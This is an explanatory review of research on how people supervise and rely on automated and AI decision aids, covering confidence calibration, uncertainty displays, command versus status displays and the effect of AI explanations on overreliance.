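The AI's overconfidence misled participants at first. In the first ten trials, they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% for the standard one. By the last ten trials, they accepted only 19% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers and were as accurate as the standard group. The standard AI was also poorly calibrated, since it was almost always right when its confidence was about 73%. Participants in every group therefore had something to learn about how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

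Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people convert the stated confidence into their own estimate:

log odds of AI being right = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. With the average starting values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, a person would interpret a stated 50% as 65%, a stated 90% as 89%, and a stated 10% as 29%. People therefore began by taking high confidence roughly at face value and treating low confidence as too pessimistic. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to how surprising the result was. Correcting for confidence that is always too high mainly requires lowering b.

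Reversed confidence is harder because w has to become negative. In that group, 44% of participants were right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These participants had mostly stopped responding to the confidence, with an average w of about zero. They had learned that it was misleading, but not that they could use it by doing the opposite of what it suggested.

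Li and Steyvers suggest that designers may be able to accept poorer calibration if people can correct for it. That would be risky for most supervisors, who don't get immediate feedback on every case as the participants did. The bias in the AI's confidence also never changed during the study, and the confidence discriminated so well that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. If a scanner is overconfident about electronics and underconfident about liquids, the officer has to learn a separate correction for each. An organisation that records the results could make these corrections in software before showing anyone the confidence.

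### How the system's confidence affects the supervisor's own

A supervisor deciding whether to overrule a system has to compare its confidence with their own. One simple policy is to follow whichever of the two is more confident. This works only if both are well calibrated, and seeing the system's confidence can change the supervisor's own.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes. Participants did 40 tasks alone, 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, and then 40 more alone. Their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer to the AI's when they worked alone again. Earlier studies had found a similar effect among people who make decisions together.

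Suppose an officer is right about 65% of difficult bags and knows it. After working with a scanner that usually shows 85% confidence, the officer might begin to feel 75% sure while still being right only 65% of the time. The officer would then overrule the scanner too often. An officer who started out overconfident might become better calibrated by working with a scanner that shows lower confidence, but only by luck.

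Li and colleagues also varied whether the AI gave advice, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions under human supervision, and whether people learned immediately if a decision was right. When people got this feedback, their confidence moved less towards the AI's. A supervisor who seldom gets feedback may therefore be more prone to this shift and less able to correct the system's confidence. Asking supervisors to record their own judgement and confidence before they see the system's would preserve an independent answer for that case. It might not prevent the longer-term shift in their confidence, since people in the experiment remained affected when they worked alone.

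### How well language models judge their own answers

Language models can report a confidence figure for almost any task, but the figure may not be well calibrated. Li and Steyvers describe current AI systems, including language models, as particularly prone to overconfidence. The most recent models are less prone to this. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that use tools to complete tasks. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

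The tasks came from two benchmarks. The 165 research tasks from GAIA involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and booking changes. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated on both benchmarks, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

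A recent model's stated confidence may therefore be a fair guide to how often it succeeds at research tasks, but a poor guide to which results to check. The models resemble scanner A in this respect, although their confidence did vary. Calibration can improve without the model getting better at recognising its mistakes. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 60% to 90%, its calibration error falls from 0.30 to zero, while its discrimination stays at 0.5. The results do not show how much of the improvement in calibration came about this way.

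Mistakes in benchmarks can make models seem worse than they are. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so an agent could be confident and correct but still be counted as overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26 tasks, where calibration looked much better than on the full set. But the smaller set makes discrimination harder to measure. Each agent attempted every task five times, so an agent that succeeded 90% of the time would have failed only 13 of 130 attempts, and these failures could all have come from three or four tasks.

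## Expressing uncertainty in numbers, words and pictures

A system with well-calibrated confidence still has to display that confidence. The table shows an 80% probability in seven forms. The first six describe when a bus will come, and the last describes which bus will come, because a list suits a question with a few possible answers.

| Format | An 80% probability in this form |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% chance that the bus comes in 8 to 15 minutes" |
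| Count | "8 times out of 10, the bus comes in 8 to 15 minutes" |
| Verbal phrase | "The bus will probably come in 8 to 15 minutes" |
| Colour scale | A timeline with the stretch from 8 to 15 minutes in the second-darkest of five shades |
| Range | A bar from 8 to 15 minutes with the label "80%" |
| Dots | Twenty dots along a timeline, 16 of them between 8 and 15 minutes |
| Prediction set | "Route 5, 7 or 11", from a method whose lists contain the right route 80% of the time |

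These forms carry slightly different information. The phrase and the colour leave out the exact figure, while the dots also let a passenger count how many fall before 10 minutes. Experiments that compare formats therefore often compare amounts of information too, and it can be hard to tell whether the format or the amount of information caused a difference in results.

### Percentages, counts, words and colours

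Natural frequencies make Bayes' rule easier to apply, but counts may lose this advantage when someone else has already done the calculation. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020), a study of weather displays for pilots, cites an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols (2009) with wind-speed forecasts. People understood a forecast better and made better decisions when it gave a 90% chance rather than 9 chances out of 10.

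Words are less precise than numbers or pictures. Some designers prefer phrases such as "very likely" because they worry that numbers will overburden people. But Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* that different people interpret the same phrase differently, and that the interpretation can also change with the context. One weather radar system for aircraft classified storm cells as hazardous, possibly hazardous or non-hazardous. Suppose a pilot should divert when the probability of a hazard is above 30%. A pilot who takes "possibly" to mean 20% will fly on, and one who takes it to mean 40% will divert.

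The RSAT study cites evidence that arbitrary choices of colour scheme also influence how much risk people see in hazardous weather. It describes pilots who underestimated the risk of areas that a map marked for avoidance, and flew through them even when the map gave probabilities. Pilots using such a map have to work out the risk for the whole route themselves, which is harder than reading the colour at one point.

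### Showing likelihood beside a yes-or-no judgement

Many aids give a verdict, and the designer only has to add how likely it is to be right. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested four ways of doing this in a follow-up to the combat experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which an aid labelled some soldiers "unknown". As Du and colleagues describe them, the displays were either integrated or separated, and showed the probability as either a pie chart or a random mesh, a patch that mixes two colours in proportion to the probability. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately, and distinguished targets better, with the integrated displays and with the mesh.

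Integration probably helped because a busy person may not look elsewhere for a probability. The mesh's advantage is harder to explain. It may give a quick impression of uncertainty without leading anyone to measure a slice, but this is a guess.

A sonar study by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), which Du and colleagues also describe, had a less encouraging result. Participants looked at simulated sonar returns and decided whether a target was present. Rings on the display indicated how likely a target was, but they did not seem to improve people's overall ability to distinguish targets from noise. If the rings carried any information that participants could not see for themselves, people who combined the rings well with their own judgment of the returns should have improved.

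*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested format more systematically in three experiments. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with or without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave its verdict and the strength of its evidence. In the first two experiments, it expressed this strength as a raw signal value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it expressed its confidence in words, alone or with a spatial display.

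These forms can be equivalent. If blue and orange images are equally common, a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of blue is the same as 80% confidence in blue. Participants performed similarly with all of them, always falling well short of what they could have achieved by optimally combining the aid's evidence with their own. Their results matched some of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled.

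Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, suggests why. In an earlier study with the same task, people did about as well with a plain verdict as with a graded judgement. If knowing the strength of the evidence helped them little, the way it was presented could make little difference.

The aid's high accuracy may also have hidden a benefit of showing how strong its evidence was. Someone who always accepted its verdict would have been right 93% of the time, so this information could mainly help with the other 7%. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment could gain more from a confidence display because their system was right only 70% of the time.

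### Dots that each stand for an equally likely outcome

A single percentage may not be enough to forecast a time or an amount. A quantile dotplot shows the whole forecast with a small number of dots. To show a bus's arrival time with 50 dots, the software divides the forecast into 50 outcomes, each with a probability of 2%, and stacks them as dots along a timeline. A passenger who will accept a 10% risk of missing the bus can count five dots from the left and plan to reach the stop before the sixth.

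Kay and colleagues (2016) developed these plots for bus arrival times and tested how well people could read probabilities from them. Fernandes and colleagues report that the variance of people's estimates was 1.15 times lower with dots than with probability curves and striped bars. This is a small gain, equivalent to reducing the typical spread of the estimates by about 7%.

Reading a probability well is useful only if it leads to a better decision, so Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions directly. In a large online experiment, each participant used one of ten versions of a bus app to decide when to catch a bus. The software then drew an arrival time at random from the forecast and showed the result. Participants' pay depended on the result, and they could earn more by waiting less at the stop.

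With 50 dots, participants' decisions had an expected payoff of 97% of the best possible, compared with about 92% with a single predicted time (a difference of 5 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 2 to 8). The dots therefore removed more than half of the shortfall from the best possible payoff. Individual participants also decided more consistently with the dots, with a standard deviation in payoff of 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 with the single time.

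Cumulative curves, which show the probability that the bus will have come by each minute, did nearly as well. They did better than ranges and ordinary probability curves, although designers often think cumulative curves are too difficult for the public. Both the dots and the cumulative curves did better than text, whose results depended on which probability it stated. A message that the bus has an 80% chance of coming in at least 5 minutes is enough for a passenger who will accept a 20% risk of missing it, but one who will accept only a 5% risk has to guess how much earlier to leave.

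Participants needed practice to benefit fully. With the best displays, the quality of their decisions rose by about 5 percentage points during the study, as they saw the results of earlier choices. People can also see uncertainty where the designer did not intend any. In pilot tests, some participants treated labels showing how late a bus was running as a sign of uncertainty, although the forecast already accounted for the delay, so the researchers removed the labels.

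### Lists that contain the right answer at a stated rate

Some systems choose among several named answers, such as the objects a scanner might have found. Such a system can give a prediction set, a list that contains the right answer at a stated rate, instead of the most likely answer with a percentage. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for making these lists. The common version, split conformal prediction, relies on test cases with known answers that were left out of the model's training.

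For a scanner that should include the right object 90% of the time, it works as follows. The designer runs the scanner on n test bags and gives each bag a score:

score = 1 − probability the scanner gave to the right object

A high score means that the scanner gave the right object a low probability. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 99 test bags (n = 99), this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the scanner will list every object to which it gives a probability of at least 15%.

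The length of the list then depends on the bag. If the scanner gives a laptop 92%, the list contains only the laptop. If it gives a laptop 40%, a camera 30%, a radio 20% and a drill 10%, the list contains the first three. A long list therefore indicates uncertainty without a number. The guarantee holds even if the scanner's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new bags come from the same mix as the test bags.

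But the guarantee covers only the average over all bags. Like an overall accuracy figure, it can hide a much higher error rate for one group, such as bags full of electronics.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such lists with 450 paid participants on three tasks. For each task, one group of 50 saw conformal sets, another saw lists of a fixed length, and a third was a control. The two kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed-length lists, a medium-sized effect (0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations). The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length showed how uncertain the system was. The experiment did not separate these two advantages.

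The lists did not always save time. People answered fastest with conformal sets on two of the tasks, but the control group was fastest on a task with emotion labels. A list leaves out most of the options, but a person still has to read it and decide how to use it.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set, such as a list of possible objects, is not fully defined, whereas decision theory specifies how to act on a calibrated probability. Suppose an officer sees the list "knife, umbrella". With the cutoff above, each object has an estimated probability of at least 15%, so the knife's could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. The officer can decide from the list if a search is warranted whenever the probability of a knife is above 2%, but not if it is warranted only above 50%. The trial with 450 people compared lists with other lists, so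 it does not show whether people would have done better with probabilities.

### Risk that builds up over time

A correct probability can mislead if it covers the wrong period. Suppose a pilot flies near a storm and has a 5% chance of meeting hazardous weather in each minute. If the minutes are independent, the probability of meeting it at least once in T minutes is:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

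If the risk of encountering the weather is 5% per minute, the pilot's chance of avoiding it for ten minutes is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the cumulative risk is about 40%. Over twenty minutes it is 64%. People tend to focus on the small risk of a single exposure and on the times when nothing happened, so they underestimate the cumulative risk.

The formula also fails when the minutes are not independent. For example, the risk might be 5% in each of ten minutes. If one storm will either stay across the route for the whole ten minutes or miss it completely, the total risk is also 5%. If ten small storms could each cross the route in a different minute, but at most one of them will, the total could be as high as 50%. A pilot cannot work out the total from the figure for each minute alone, but a forecasting model that follows the storms can calculate it.

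The RSAT study tested whether people benefit from seeing the total probability that a flight will come too close to hazardous weather. The 324 participants, all students at Georgia Tech, looked at radar images and judged whether a flight path would come within 20 nautical miles of the weather in the next 45 minutes. On some trials they compared two routes. A control group saw only the radar, while the other groups also saw, beside each route, the percentage chance of coming too close at least once. The study varied how accurate these percentages were.

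Students also rated their confidence in each decision, and the study compared the groups using Brier scores:

skill = 1 − (group's Brier score / control group's Brier score)

The control group scored about 0.25, which is what someone would get by always saying 50%. Students had a skill of 0.07 with percentages about as accurate as current weather models could provide, and 0.41 with percentages far more accurate than forecasters are likely to achieve.

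Students could have done much better by copying the display. Copying the less accurate percentages, which had a Brier score of 0.17, would have given a skill of 0.32, and copying the most accurate, which had a score of 0.04, would have given 0.84. Students achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement with the less accurate percentages and half with the most accurate. Some caution was sensible, because nobody had told them how accurate the percentages were and they had to learn this from feedback.

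Because the control group saw no probability at all, the experiment shows the value of providing one but gives little evidence about how to present it. The study does cite one result on wording. Doyle (1997) found that people understood cumulative risk better when it was given as the probability that an event would happen at least once than as the probability that it would never happen. For the pilot near the storm, this favours "40% chance of meeting hazardous weather" over "60% chance of avoiding it".

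### Hedges from language models

Language models can express uncertainty in ordinary sentences. Kim and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers with answers that included hedges such as "I'm not sure". According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the hedges reduced people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers.

Accepting fewer answers can make people's decisions better or worse. Suppose a hedge cuts acceptance from 80% to 60% for right and wrong answers alike. If the model is right 90% of the time, people's correct decisions (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) fall from 74% to 58%. If the model is right 30% of the time, they rise from 38% to 46%. People are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones in either case. Hedges have to appear mainly on wrong answers to help people tell the difference.

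Poelitz and colleagues tested this with a puzzle. A person who could see the target pattern told an AI which pieces to place, but could not see the AI's board. The instructions were often ambiguous, and the AI tended to repeat them instead of describing the piece it had chosen. 210 people read recordings of these exchanges, judged whether the AI had picked the right piece, and chose whether to accept the move. The AI was right only 36% of the time. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often people decided correctly, calculated from this rate and the two acceptance rates.

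| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

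With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves helped further, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong. The AI was also wrong so often that rejecting every move would have been correct 64% of the time.

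A real system has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, which was a poor guide to errors here. The researchers asked the model, GPT-4.1, how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its answers were widely spread. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% error rate for all moves. Acceptance of the 13 right moves with a hedge fell from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. These changes were not shown to be statistically significant, but they suggest that once a system hedges some answers, people may take the others as safe.

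The model's uncertainty rose clearly when instructions were vague. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, errors increased sharply but uncertainty hardly changed, because the model often chose a look-alike with nearly as much confidence as it had shown in the right piece. The newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 behaved similarly. Hedges based on this uncertainty would therefore often be missing where people most needed them. Participants judged recordings and could not question the AI, so a live conversation might give them more chances to find a mistake.

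### When the format matters

Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, propose that a display of uncertainty should match the problem. It should show uncertainty in space if people have to judge where something is, and in time if they have to judge when something will happen. In an earlier study that they cite, people estimated when a ship would reach a pier. An animated display of uncertainty improved their performance under the most difficult conditions, while spatial and numerical displays did not.

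In one study, 15 US submarine officers had to decide when they knew another vessel's location well enough to fire a simulated torpedo. A submarine usually locates other vessels by listening, which gives the direction of a sound but not the vessel's distance, course or speed. Several combinations of these can fit the same sounds. The officers saw the possible solutions either in a table or on maps and plots. The torpedo hit 80% of the time with the maps and plots and 62% with the table.

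Only officers who did not teach tactics hit more often with the spatial display. They hit 75% of the time with it and 54% overall, which implies a hit rate of roughly a third with the table. The experts hit 84% of the time overall, and the display made no difference to their hit rate. Officers also made fewer remarks that showed mental work, such as estimating a distance themselves, when they used the spatial display.

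This evidence is weaker than it looks. Kirschenbaum and colleagues report a significant difference between the displays, but they count 37 hits and misses when 15 officers with two scenarios each should have produced 30. In a sample of either size, a gap between 80% and 62% could easily arise by chance. The spatial display also gave somewhat more information, because it covered all the possible solutions while the table listed only the most likely.

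Even so, the explanation fits the bus experiment. Format matters when it spares people a step they would otherwise do badly or leave out, such as turning a table into a map or working out the risk of arriving at a particular minute. Experts may already do that step well. Format mattered little in Bartlett and McCarley's task, where people could probably understand each version of the cue but still had to weigh it against their own judgment of the dots. Better wording also doesn't help if the hedge appears on the wrong answers.

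Even a good picture can take too long to read. An officer with two seconds per bag cannot count five dots the way a passenger can. If the organisation has already decided what risk justifies a search, the software can compare the probability with that threshold and mark the bags above it. It can still show the percentage beside the mark for an officer who has time to use it.

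## Describing the situation, recommending an action, giving reasons

A scanner's 80% confidence rating helps an officer only if the officer knows what the rating refers to. A status display describes the situation, for example "dense block next to wires". A command display recommends an action, such as "open this bag". Either can include a reason, such as "the block has the shape and density of a battery pack".

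After reading a description, the officer still has to choose a response, which takes time but gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. They can act on a command immediately, but may have nothing to compare it with. Adding a reason to the command could restore some of the chance to notice a mistake, or it could make the command more convincing.

### Status and command displays in the cockpit

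Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested status displays against command displays, using the kind of icing system with which McGuirl and Sarter later studied confidence. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The researchers also varied how accurate the aid was, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether pilots used the autopilot.

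Accurate information helped pilots handle the ice with either display. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than pilots with no aid, particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can check this against how the aircraft is handling before choosing a response, whereas one who sees only an instruction must first infer the diagnosis behind it. Pilots also have less knowledge to check the information against in unfamiliar conditions. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it, and the size of the differences is uncertain because each group had only nine pilots.

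Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume perfect reliability. That standard seems too strict. Let r be the share of cases in which the system is right, g the extra benefit of a right command over a right description, and l the extra harm of a wrong command over a wrong description. The command display is better on average when

r > l / (g + l)

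If the extra harm is nine times the extra benefit, the system has to be right more than 90% of the time for a command display to be the better choice. The system in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment was right 70% of the time, so a command display would have been better only if the extra harm was less than about 2.3 times the extra benefit. That is unlikely when the harm is a stall and the benefit is a somewhat quicker or surer response.

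### What supervisors gain and lose as automation does more

A system that recommends an action takes over more of the task than one that describes the situation. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) examined the effects of such increases in automation in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They say that the degree of automation rises when a system does more of the work at one stage of a task or takes over a later stage.

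Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from worst to best, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If people do better with a status display than with no aid, and better still with a command display, τ is 1; if they do worse at each step, it is −1. The table gives the average τ for each outcome.

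| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tends to improve routine performance but make people perform worse when they have to take over. The researchers compare this to felling trees, since a taller tree has farther to fall. The evidence on workload is weaker, because two experiments found a strong rise and the average fell just short of statistical significance. Because τ does not measure the size of an effect, a small loss that appears in every experiment gives the same value as a disastrous one.

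The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared support for interpreting information with support for choosing an action. Their average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The −0.90 average has limited support because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

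In this analysis, a breakdown means that the automation stops and the person has to do the task by hand. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots instead had an aid that kept working but gave them wrong information. People can notice that a system has stopped without judging its output, but they need some way to test its advice to catch errors.

### Displays that show goals, reasoning and forecasts

One response is to keep the recommendation and show more of the basis for it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model of what an intelligent system should show its supervisor, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, its uncertainty about them and its chance of success.

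At level 1, the display of a robot that carries supplies for soldiers might show that the robot is taking the northern track to a meeting point. At level 2, it might add that the robot chose this track to save time. At level 3, it might predict arrival in 12 minutes with a third of the battery left, and mark an obstacle whose position is uncertain.

Seeing the system's reasoning is useful when the supervisor has information the system lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a case in which an agent (a system that pursues goals with some independence) plans around three constraints. A supervisor with newer intelligence reports may know that one constraint no longer matters and can tell the agent to ignore it. Without the reasoning, the supervisor might not realise that a better plan exists.

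This review describes an experiment that tested the model with a simulated robot of this kind. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot on a display that used icons to limit reading. Each participant used four versions of the display: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. When the display included predicted outcomes, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better than with levels 1 and 2 alone. They also trusted it more, and their workload did not rise. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

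This is good evidence that people absorbed the information. However, the reported measures were awareness, trust and workload, which don't show whether people would have overruled the robot when it made a poor choice.

Research on people who supervise several unmanned vehicles comes closer to that question. RoboLeader, an agent that acts as a go-between for one person and a team of robots, reduced people's workload and improved their performance. But when it had a high level of autonomy, people tended to accept its decisions without checking them. Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that recommended plans for a group of vehicles. As the agent's display covered more levels of the model, people performed better and trusted it more, without taking longer or having a greater workload.

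Other tasks have given less favourable results. Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed people the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors behind an automatic target classifier. People classified more targets correctly, but took longer and had a higher workload. A supervisor with only seconds to decide might miss the deadline despite the gain in accuracy.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that across their own studies, including the one with the supply robot, performance improved consistently as agents became more transparent. Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, found no such benefit in a simulated military surveillance task. Participants could hand a task over to an automated aid, and he varied how reliable the aid was and how much it explained. Participants trusted the aid more when it was more reliable, but the amount of explanation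 affected neither their trust nor how often or how quickly they handed over the task. Lehman suggests that the main task left them too busy to use anything beyond the recommendation. They were also reluctant to give up control, even when this made them run out of time.

### When explanations raise acceptance and nothing else

If people perform better when an AI explains its advice, that does not prove they used the explanation to judge the advice. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and the AI was right 87% of the time. If people followed the AI on a random half of the cases, they would be right 69% of the time. If an explanation persuaded them to follow it on 70% of the cases, still at random, their accuracy would rise to 76%, although they would be no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

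Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this weakness throughout the earlier research. Explanations had improved people's decisions in several studies, but in each one where the comparison was possible, the AI alone would have done better. They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that following it more often would not in itself improve accuracy. An explanation could help only by showing people when to follow the AI.

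Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Every group with an AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that best supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers wrote or adapted from a textbook, because they knew of no automatic method for generating a reasonable one.

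On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

This average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was right, people who saw an explanation for its answer did better than people who saw only its confidence. When it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and logic questions, because the explanation had made them more willing to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

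For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged these reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the mistakes clearly and learned to depend on the AI less. The highlighted words may also have looked like poor evidence to someone who could already tell what the reviewer thought.

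The researchers also tested a display that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. After rejecting the advice, they still had to solve the problem themselves, and the display did not make that easier.

### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes too much effort. As with alarms, checking is worthwhile only if the average loss it prevents outweighs the effort. Reading an explanation of a film review, for example, can take about as much effort as reading the review, so the explanation hardly makes checking easier. An explanation should help most when the task is hard to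 do alone and the explanation is easy to check.

They tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, presumably because they could easily solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it made them accept fewer wrong answers and solve more mazes correctly. Checking a highlighted path for walls is much easier than solving such a maze from the beginning. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium mazes, but found none.

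The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants were given the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", instead of highlighting, and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation.

In the easiest version to check, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who used it accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only about three, which is too few to show that people never would. More importantly, a real system that could detect the illegal step could rule out that exit instead of recommending it. The result shows that people reject advice they can see is wrong, but a designer can rarely mark the mistakes in advance.

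Higher pay also helped. In another experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. The AI was wrong a fifth of the time, so checking could earn people at most an extra 0.2 cents per maze on average at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the gain at the higher rate would fall to half a cent. As a system becomes more reliable, checking has to take less effort for people to bother with it, unless the remaining mistakes are very serious.

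### Explanations from language models

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested such explanations on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT.

In the first experiment, 27 students had to find the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer and rose after the explanation. The explanations included text and heatmaps, neither designed specially for the task.

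A second experiment with 100 students compared separate groups and also found no significant benefit from explanations on these puzzles. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanation found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. That difference was not quite statistically significant.

The results for the logic questions were very different. Each of four groups of 20 students answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six of them.

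| Information shown with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Corrected when wrong | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89% | 48% | 73% |

In this study, the language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. The group given these explanations was the only one to beat the AI's 60% accuracy, but it still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study, by contrast, had mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's answers.

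Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question because a student can compare each step with the text, whereas the student has to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. That is plausible, but the two tasks also used different models, and the explanations may have differed in quality. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences, so the explanations may have left out steps that a student could have checked.

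In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. For each claim, they could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They always saw the AI's certainty, and with one click they could check the two documents behind the verdict. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation.

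| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

All three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, with no significant differences between the groups. The explanations therefore neither helped people choose which verdicts to use nor noticeably misled them. People who had an explanation opened fewer documents and judged the verdicts about as well as people without one, so the explanation seems to have served as a summary of the evidence.

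This saving could become a risk if an explanation misrepresents its documents. Some participants caught errors by comparing the two, but people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, so they may be the most likely to skip this check. Participants also did not always judge the evidence well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

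### Reasons that a person can check

These results suggest that a reason helps people tell right advice from wrong when it makes the advice easier to verify. A highlighted path does this in a large maze, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Highlights in a review show which words support the AI's answer, but they usually don't make the answer easier to verify, because the reader still has to decide what the whole review means.

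The maze experiments are the best evidence for this condition because they directly varied how much effort checking took. The other studies are consistent with it but differ in too many ways to prove it. For the baggage scanner, the condition favours outlining the suspicious object over describing its density, because the officer can look at the outlined area immediately but can't measure density by eye.

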